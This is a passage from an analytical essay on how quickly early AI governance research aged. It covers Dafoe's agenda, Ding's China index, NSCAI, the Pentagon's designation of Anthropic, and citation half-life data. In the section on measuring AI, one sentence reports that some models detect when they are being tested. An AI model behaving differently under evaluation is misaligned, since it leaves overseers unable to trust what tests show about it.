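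| Moonshot | Chinese start-up, 2023 | No | Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest open-weight model |
| DeepSeek | Offshoot of a Chinese hedge fund, 2023 | No | Behind Moonshot among open-weight developers |
| Alibaba | Chinese online retailer | Yes | Qwen4-Max is a closed model that Alibaba says rivals American ones |

The older technology companies are still powerful. Microsoft, Amazon and Google own many of the data centres that newer developers rent, and hold stakes in those developers. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* warns that such companies could extend their market power across AI, and its first goal is more competition among providers of computing power. Dafoe's prediction of an oligopoly has so far held, although control of data centres explains the oligopoly better than control of customer data does.

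### China's data

Dafoe asked how much China would gain from its ability to "collect and share citizen data" and shut out foreign competitors. Others were more certain, including Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, who called data the "primary means of production" and thought China was best placed to exploit AI.

Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, tested this claim numerically. He estimated each country's share of the world total for four drivers of AI development, using rough measures such as chip production, conference papers and investment. For data, he used mobile phone subscriptions.

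| Driver | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial AI | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Average | 17 | 33 |

China led only in data. To find how important data would have to be for the countries to draw level, let w be its weight and give each of the other drivers a weight of 1:

20w + 48.5 = 5.5w + 124.6, so w ≈ 5.2

Ding concluded that China's AI capabilities were about half of America's. For China to match the United States, data would have to count about five times as much as hardware, research or business, though Ding's own estimate was "over four times". He also cited Helen Toner's warning that future AI might need less ready-made data.

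Phone subscriptions were an especially poor measure of data for language models. Doubling the number of phone users does not double the useful text available to a developer, and only about 5 per cent of Common Crawl's pages are in Chinese. Ding partly anticipated the problem. He wrote that China's closed internet could reserve data for Chinese companies, but that China might be left out if other countries shared their data more freely. The public web was close to a shared store of this kind, though Chinese developers could copy it too.

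Hardware, where China was weakest, turned out to matter more. If it counts four times as much as each other driver in Ding's index, China's score falls to 12 and America's rises to 38. Yet Chinese developers have stayed close behind American ones. The index measured shares of the world's resources, which are a poor guide to how quickly one country can copy another. Ding was more accurate about copying. He noted that Chinese researchers could quickly reproduce the most advanced algorithms from anywhere, though he thought they still lacked fundamental innovation.

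In November 2017 China's science ministry chose four companies to lead national AI projects: Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. Giving each company its own task was natural in the AI of the time. DeepSeek, which later surprised the world, was not among them. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had bought AI chips for its trading. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 put the final training run at 2.8 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. The figure leaves out staff, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips, but it shows what good engineering could do with limited hardware. After DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, alarmed investors wiped almost $600 billion off Nvidia's value in a day.

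The premise about China's data is "overtaken", but a broader American fear is still unresolved. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise on AI and security. Its *Final Report Executive Summary*, from March 2021, warned that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade. That decade runs until 2031, and as of December 2026 the best public models are still American. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding argued that such comparisons pay too much attention to invention. He thinks China is weaker at spreading new technology through its economy, which may matter more for a technology with so many uses.

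### Universities and the cost of staying close

NSCAI expected universities to remain central to AI development. Its *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) described American innovation as a "triangular alliance" of academia, government and industry, and proposed long-term awards for leading researchers. The commission's chairs listed GPT-3 alongside fighter-jet simulations and brain implants, describing it as a text generator that wrote "as if" it were human.

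By its final report, the commission feared that only a few big companies and powerful states would have the resources for the biggest AI breakthroughs, as quoted in a reader's summary, *Final Report presents the NSCAI’s strategy for winning the artificial intelligence era* (2021).

 The commission asked for $40 billion to expand federal AI research and open it to more people, and called this a modest down payment.

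The gap between industry and academia was already wide. In 2011, new AI PhDs were equally likely to go into universities or industry, but by 2020 nearly 70 per cent chose industry, according to Stanford HAI (2024), a research institute. Many of industry's models were more than 50 times larger than academic ones. Academics who had any AI chips typically had one to eight, according to a Stanford report that the Atlantic Council quotes, while industry researchers might have thousands.

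The commission backed a shared national pool of computing power and data as one remedy. Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023) describes a government task force's request to Congress for $2.6 billion over six years to build it. If an H100 chip costs $30,000, the full sum would buy about 87,000 chips, less than 6 per cent of the capacity of the largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of. The programme started in 2024 and can help academics study models, but this much money could not put them back at the frontier. The premise about universities is "overtaken", and the figures on PhDs suggest that it was already doubtful in 2020.

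### Governments as customers

Dafoe thought states might try to "control, close, and securitize" AI research once it looked strategic. He asked which legal tools they could use and how companies might respond. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that only nine of the 72 projects they studied had military connections, mostly through grants for basic research. They expected governments to act mainly as regulators. NSCAI wanted government to play a more prominent role but said it was "not calling for a state-directed economy", as the South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China* reported.

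Governments now treat AI as strategic, and American controls on chip exports are one result. But they have left companies to build the leading models. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each for technology it might once have developed itself.

A dispute with Anthropic showed how much pressure a customer of this size can apply. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's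 designation by two votes to one, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Shevlane had recommended structured access because it lets a developer keep control after a model is in use. That control also means a supplier might change or restrict a tool that a military customer relies on. Both concerns are reasonable, and the early work on access had focused on customers a developer could refuse.

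The designation punished Anthropic for its terms of sale but did not set its research agenda, and the company released Claude Fable 5.2 six weeks after the ruling. The premise that states would take over the research is therefore "overtaken" so far, while Dafoe's looser suggestion that they would seek control has held. China's government also steers companies without running their laboratories. Ding reported in 2018 that more than 35 technology companies had set up Communist Party committees, and since 2023 China has required providers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment. A government that believed superintelligence was close might still take over the research.

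### Advice that reached the wrong people

Some advice targeted organisations that no longer mattered much to frontier AI development. University research review boards, which Fitzgerald and colleagues supported, would not have covered OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek. They did write that such boards would matter less if academic projects kept declining. Similarly, policies that treated stores of personal data as the key to AI power may protect privacy, but they would have done little to slow a developer that trained on the public web.

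Advice about companies remained much more useful because it didn't depend on which company led. Fitzgerald and colleagues called for attention to how AI companies govern themselves, including pressure from employees, and for government regulation. Some of the early research also reached Anthropic, though it wasn't addressed to the company, through Clark and Amodei, who had helped write it while they worked at OpenAI.

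Researchers were right to address advice to governments, but they sometimes overestimated how far those governments' authority would reach. Baum thought policy could be simpler because AI projects were concentrated in the United States and allied countries. That is still true for the most capable models. But an American law can't make Moonshot, a Chinese company, test a model before publishing it, and once the weights are online, anyone in an allied country can download them.

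## What the cases share, and how fast the research aged

Most of the early guesses about who would lead AI development were wrong, as were several about what AI would do and how its makers would share it. The table lists the main premise of each of the nine cases, the event that tested it, and the number of months from publication to that event.

| Work | Date | Main premise | Event that tested it | Months | Verdict |
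|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | July 2014 | Advanced AI will pursue goals over long periods | GPT-3, May 2020 | 70 | Reversed |
| Yudkowsky's "fire alarm" essay, as Barnett read it | October 2017 | The public and governments will not notice in time | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 61 | Overtaken |
| Hwang on computing power | March 2018 | Chips give governments a point of control | US export controls, October 2022 | 55 | Held |
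| Dafoe's agenda, on the technology | August 2018 | AI systems remain narrow | GPT-3, May 2020 | 21 | Overtaken |
| Dafoe's agenda, on who would lead | August 2018 | Customer data will keep a few firms ahead | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 51 | Overtaken |
| OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 | February 2019 | Serious misuse is near | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 45 | Mistimed |
| OpenAI's interface for GPT-3 | June 2020 | High training costs delay copies | Leak of LLaMA, March 2023 | 33 | Held, with shorter delays |
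| The EU's draft AI law | April 2021 | A provider can state its system's purpose in advance | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 19 | Overtaken |
| The Partnership on AI's publication rules | May 2021 | Developers want to publish | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 18 | Overtaken |

The median interval is 45 months, but the numbers are rough. For example, the Partnership on AI published its rules in May 2021, 18 months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, its most important product, on a website without a conference paper. The interval would be 22 months if it ended in March 2023, when OpenAI broke the premise more clearly by declining to describe how it had built GPT-4. A stricter judge could say the premise was already failing 11 months before the rules appeared, because OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since June 2020. The starting date is also uncertain, because the Partnership had spent two years consulting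 people before it published.

The intervals also can't show whether research was ageing faster by 2021. For five of the nine premises, the test was ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the interval is just the time from publication to that date. Work published in May 2021 could last at most 18 months before that test, however good it was.

### What the lasting premises had in common

Both premises that held concern the cost and scarcity of computing power, which suggests that claims about physical inputs outlast claims about which abilities AI will have and when. A plausible reason is that a new chip factory is enormously expensive, whereas one successful training run can overturn a claim about what AI cannot do. If two "held" verdicts were assigned at random among the nine rows, they would fall on these two only once in 36 times. But that figure overstates the evidence for the pattern,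 because anyone who looks for a pattern after seeing the verdicts will probably find one. The two premises are also closely related, since training is expensive largely because it needs so many scarce chips.

There are counterexamples on both sides. OpenAI's estimate of how fast training compute would grow concerned a physical input, yet within a few years it proved far too high. The link between training compute and ability also weakened once reasoning models appeared, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that this is a problem for compute thresholds. Conversely, Dafoe's expectation that AI's abilities would remain uneven held up, although it has nothing to do with hardware. The narrower claim that advanced chips are scarce and that a few governments can restrict them lasted, but predictions of how many chips developers would use, or what they would get from them,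 did not.

Researchers also disagreed about whether restricting exports was wise. A 2019 article by Jade Leung, Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Dafoe called export controls a poor tool for technologies such as AI unless governments used them carefully, and a niche one at best. Three years later, the United States made such controls central to its policy on Chinese AI. Hwang's premise that governments could control chips held, but the article may still have been right about the value of doing so, since Chinese developers have stayed only months behind.

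Another possibility is that questions stay useful longer than recommendations. GovAI's own summary of Dafoe's 2018 agenda calls it "an enumeration of the questions that could be pivotal", and most of those questions are still worth asking. Crick draws a similar lesson in *Seven years of AI research*, which looks back on a 2019 research agenda from outside the governance field. He was one of its more than fifty contributors. He thinks they were right to treat AI as a problem of institutions and skills as well as technology, but missed how quickly it would reach everyday work. He concludes that papers written at speed by many people "identify questions more reliably than they answer them".

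Questions can lose their value too. After GPT-3, there was little point in asking which language skills a machine would learn first. How a conference should handle a dangerous paper is still a good question for biology, but it has little bearing on companies that publish almost nothing about their best models. Some recommendations have lasted well. When Clark and his colleagues at OpenAI announced GPT-2, they urged governments to measure AI's abilities, and Britain set up an institute to do so in 2023. *Advanced AI Governance* separates research that clarifies problems from research that identifies policy options, and it treats concrete proposals as further work. The cases suggest that how long work stays useful depends less on its type than on how many separate reasons support it. Clark's recommendation lasted because it made sense whether AI turned out to be cheap or expensive, open or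 secret.

Advice tied to a particular organisation or way of releasing AI did not consistently age fastest. The Partnership on AI's rules, which relied on conferences, have the shortest interval in the table, but mainly because they came last, so the verdicts are better evidence. Rules for university review boards would have missed OpenAI and Anthropic, and when China's science ministry chose its leading AI companies in 2017, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not yet exist. But Nvidia and TSMC, which Hwang named in 2018, matter even more now, and two of the largest projects in Fitzgerald and colleagues' 2020 survey went on to build leading models. Companies also still use structured access, which is a way of releasing a model.

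A better explanation may be that premises lasted when more would have had to change for them to fail. The claim that AI systems were narrow failed when one company trained one model. To make chips useless as a point of control, somebody would have to break a few companies' hold on chip design, manufacturing and factory equipment, or find a way to train leading models with very little hardware. This explanation fits Nvidia and TSMC as well as the premises that failed, but it too comes from nine cases whose outcomes are already known.

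### How quickly other research ages

One independent measure of how fast research ages is how long researchers keep citing it. Davis and Cochran (2015), in *Cited Half-Life of the Journal Literature*, studied 13,455 journals from 1997 to 2013. A journal's cited half-life in a given year is the median age of its articles cited that year. The study had no category for AI governance, which was too new, but it had categories for related fields.

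| Field | Mean cited half-life, 1997–2013 |
|---|---|
| International relations | 6.9 years |
| Artificial intelligence | 6.9 years |
| Political science | 8.0 years |
| Law | 8.1 years |
| Ethics | 8.3 years |

By this measure, AI research used to age no faster than research on diplomacy, but that changed during the next decade. In *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, Nguyen and Eger (2024) examined the reference lists of about 300,000 papers. In AI fields, the average age of a cited paper fell from over 12 years in 2013 to under 7 in 2022. It barely changed in the rest of computer science and mostly rose in other subjects. These averages are not comparable with the half-lives in the table. In language processing, papers at least ten years old fell from 14 per cent of references to under 4 per cent.

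AI researchers also published far more papers in 2022 than in 2013, so there was more recent work to cite. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) allowed for such growth in *Citation Amnesia*, a study of about 240 million papers from 20 fields. They still found a shift towards citing newer work, which was strongest in language processing and machine learning.

Citations are an imperfect guide to whether a conclusion still holds. People cite famous mistakes, and they stop citing ideas that everyone has absorbed, a pattern the information scientist Eugene Garfield called "obliteration by incorporation". For example, few people who treat chips as a policy tool today need to cite Hwang. Still, researchers who rely on increasingly recent work probably find the older work less useful, or have stopped reading it.

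Governments rely on much older research. *Overton* (Szomszor and Adie, 2022) analysed 4.5 million documents from governments, think tanks and international bodies. Only about 12 per cent of the files cited any research. The work they cited was about ten years old on average, and this changed little between 2000 and 2020. At that pace, a typical policy document would cite Dafoe's 2018 agenda in 2028, but every premise in the table was tested in under six years. Officials working on AI may well read newer work than officials in general, and many will have heard the researchers' arguments in person long before they cited a paper.

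People who write AI policy have felt the pressure too. *Regulating Reality* (2025) draws on interviews with people who had worked with the Partnership on AI on rules for synthetic media, such as fabricated video. Several said that ChatGPT had changed their sense of how fast they had to respond. One thought that policies "become irrelevant very quickly". The faster pace also made it harder to consult people early and often, as the Partnership had done when writing its publication rules.

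### Findings about particular models

Research on specific AI models ages faster still. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, traced how scientists used 62 language models, working from more than 108,000 papers that cited them. A model's lifespan in this study is the time its yearly use stays at or above half its peak. Models released in 2019 reached their peak after 4.0 years and those from 2023 after 1.5. Each later year of release shortened the lifespan by about 23 per cent, so over four years it falls to

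0.77⁴ ≈ 0.35

or about a third of its original length. The year of release predicted a model's lifespan better than its size or whether scientists could download it. Trišović had to leave out models whose use was still rising, which could make recent ones look shorter-lived than they are. But the result changed only modestly when the analysis required a longer record for each model.

Researchers therefore often test models that newer ones have already replaced. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched 18,574 papers that evaluated language models and scored the models on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. In the median paper, the tested model was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of testing, or about nine months of progress at the pace since late 2024. The gap was growing by about four points a year. Gringras and Salahshoor estimated most of the testing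 dates, and among the 746 papers that gave one, the gap was only 3.5 points. The papers' wording may do more harm than the gap, because in about half of the abstracts, researchers drew conclusions about "AI" in general from tests of particular models.

Dafoe's sentence that AI systems "remain narrow" has the same weakness. It was true of the systems of August 2018, but a reader in 2020 could easily have taken it as a fact about AI in general. Iacono (2026) proposes in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* that researchers date each claim and judge how soon it will need checking. In a small, hand-picked sample of 40 studies from the year to July 2026, the newest model tested was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared, and only three studies clearly repeated any of their tests on a newer model. Iacono expects claims about what AI can do to expire quickly and findings about people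 and institutions to last longer, and calls "half-life" a metaphor because no single rate of decay applies to all claims.

The nine cases support this only in part. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey found widespread unease about AI, and that finding still looks right. But the expectation that people would fail to notice AI was also a claim about people and institutions, and later events made it outdated.

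Medical research on large language models has fallen further behind the models themselves, and slow research methods are not the main reason. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analysed 11,628 records published between January 2023 and June 2026. Over that period, the average time between a model's release and the publication of a study naming it grew from about four months to eighteen. Randomised trials, the most rigorous studies, tested models released a median of 21 months earlier. Trials lagged further because 62 per cent of them tested a discontinued model family, compared with 16 per cent of preprints (papers posted before peer review). Among studies of families still under development, trials were no further behind than other studies. However, only 22 trials tested a current family, so the analysis may have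 missed some effect of slow methods, such as the time it takes to recruit patients.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that researchers can swap in a newer model. Governance researchers could similarly state which conclusions depend on how AI currently works and what would follow if that changed. Chatham House, a British policy institute, advises policymakers to explore alternative assumptions, rather than avoid assumptions altogether, and to ask whose interests each one serves. For instance, the 2021 proposal to exempt general-purpose AI from the EU's law assumed that developers could not assess uses they had never heard of, which was partly true but also served the developers' interests.

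### Were the cases picked by hindsight?

Anyone choosing old papers to examine in 2026 knows about ChatGPT and will notice the papers it contradicted or confirmed. The publication lists in GovAI's annual reports offer a partial check on this bias, because GovAI compiled them before anyone knew which work would matter.

GovAI's list for 2018 has ten entries. Besides Dafoe's agenda, it includes the report on malicious uses of AI, Ding's study of China and the survey of AI researchers, all of which contain claims that events could test. Most of the other six did not depend on what kind of AI would succeed. One of them, Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", is about whether some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world were governed very differently. Events between 2018 and 2026 could not settle that question.

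The later lists contain more work of this kind, along with some that language models made more relevant:

- In "How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?", Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled attacks on flawed software. More investment helped attackers at first, but beyond a certain level it helped defenders. This bears directly on models that find software flaws, and it is too early to tell which stage the world is in.
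- "The Windfall Clause" (2020) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to share their profits if they ever capture an extremely large part of the world economy. No company has come close enough to test it.
- "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" (2020), by Dafoe and several DeepMind researchers, asked how to build AI systems that cooperate with people and with one another. That was a specialised subject until companies began to sell AI agents.
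- "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020), a report by Brundage and 58 others, suggested ways for outsiders to check what AI developers say about their systems. The need has grown as developers disclose less.

The nine cases therefore probably make the field look worse than a random sample would. Many of the 13 main publications on GovAI's list for 2020 concern law, competition or international politics and assume little about how the technology would develop. But such papers lasted partly because there was less in them to get wrong. The lists also cover only one group and leave out projects that the group abandoned.

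Hindsight affects the choice of premise as well as the choice of paper. Dafoe's agenda is marked "overtaken" in the table because it described AI systems as narrow. The verdict would have been "held" if the table had used the agenda's lines about text "waiting to be read" on the internet. Only a reader who knows what happened would single out either passage. A fairer test would draw papers at random and ask people to list the main premises before anyone looked up the outcomes. Hindsight could still affect their choices, because it would be hard to find people who had not heard of ChatGPT.

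### Clark's response: choose policies that work in any future

Five years after GPT-2, Clark concluded that people in his position can often tell what AI will make possible, but are bad at predicting when, on what scale and with how much harm. He therefore distrusted policies designed for one imagined future. He had come to disagree with proposals to license AI developers or halt development worldwide, and cited as a warning the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which seems to have discouraged the building of reactors. He preferred to advocate a few ideas that would be good in every future, and was most confident about government measurement of AI. Many disputes over AI policy are really about how fast particular abilities are improving, so better measurements would help whoever turned out to be right.

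A policy that is good in every future can still be the wrong choice. Suppose that measurement is worth 1 whatever happens, while licensing is worth 10 if a very dangerous model is close and −3 if it isn't. If p is the probability that such a model is close, the two policies are equally good when

10p − 3(1 − p) = 1, so p ≈ 0.31

Anyone who thinks the danger is more likely than that should prefer licensing, even though licensing does harm in one of the two futures. Clark could answer that nobody knows p, and that measurement is the way to find out. That answer works if governments can act in time on what they learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major laws typically take years.

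Measuring AI has also become harder since Clark first recommended it. Some models now detect when they are being tested, and results depend heavily on how testers set a model up. Among the papers on reasoning models that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full, only 21 per cent stated whether the researchers had switched reasoning on. Government testers can avoid that mistake, and some can demand access that academics lack, which strengthens the case for giving them the job. But they can only inform decisions that others have to make, and Britain, which has one of the world's most experienced testing institutes, still has no AI law.

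Clark admitted much of this. He wrote that strict regulation might prove necessary if AI kept improving as he expected, and he worried that he and his colleagues were repeating their 2019 mistakes with newer models. As a co-founder of Anthropic, he also had a financial interest in which rules governments adopted. His argument therefore deserves careful checking, but it could still be right, and licences might even have protected Anthropic from smaller competitors.

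### Dafoe's response: train people who can adapt

Dafoe had a different answer in his 2020 essay. Under what he called the product model, research is worth funding for its written answers, much as vaccine research is worth funding for the vaccine. He thought this was the wrong way to value AI governance research, and quoted Eisenhower: "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable." He compared the research to basic science, where a government chooses projects for their quality but also gains trained people, professional networks and the ability to use discoveries made elsewhere. Under this "field-building" model, a paper whose premises fail can still have been worth writing if its author learned how export controls work and came to know the officials who run them.

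He also wanted researchers to prepare for several kinds of future, including one with a single superintelligent machine, one with a large and varied population of AI systems, and one in which AI changes economies and armies much as electricity did. He therefore wanted specialists in subjects such as nuclear deterrence and competition law to work alongside computer scientists. GovAI's work in 2020 was varied, covering topics from the privacy of contact-tracing apps to whether women's suffrage makes war less likely. GovAI also grew to nine core researchers by the end of that year.

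But a mistaken premise can last longer in people than in a paper, as an example in Dafoe's own essay shows. He credits experts such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer with much of the progress towards a plan for international control of atomic weapons. In a footnote, he adds that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, did much to persuade American leaders that the United States would keep its nuclear monopoly for a long time. They believed him because he controlled the information that could have corrected him. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, but Groves's expertise and access to power had made his error more influential.

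Dafoe's claim that perhaps 80 per cent of the value lies outside the written research is also very difficult to test. One way would be to compare the later work of GovAI's 2019 summer fellows with that of applicants who narrowly missed a place. If the fellows did much more useful work, that would be evidence that the fellowship had added something and not merely picked talented people. But five fellows are too few to show this, so the comparison would need many years of applicants. It would also need some agreement on what counts as useful work.

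Dafoe qualified his claim in two ways that make it more convincing. He thought researchers should still try to write good papers, because that is how they gain expertise and credibility. He also wrote that written answers matter more once a problem becomes clear and urgent. Several problems had reached that point by 2026. The European Commission has to decide whether training compute still identifies the models that need the closest scrutiny, and developers covered by American state laws have to write down how they assess catastrophic risks. The 80 per cent estimate may have been reasonable in 2020, but by Dafoe's reasoning it should be lower now.
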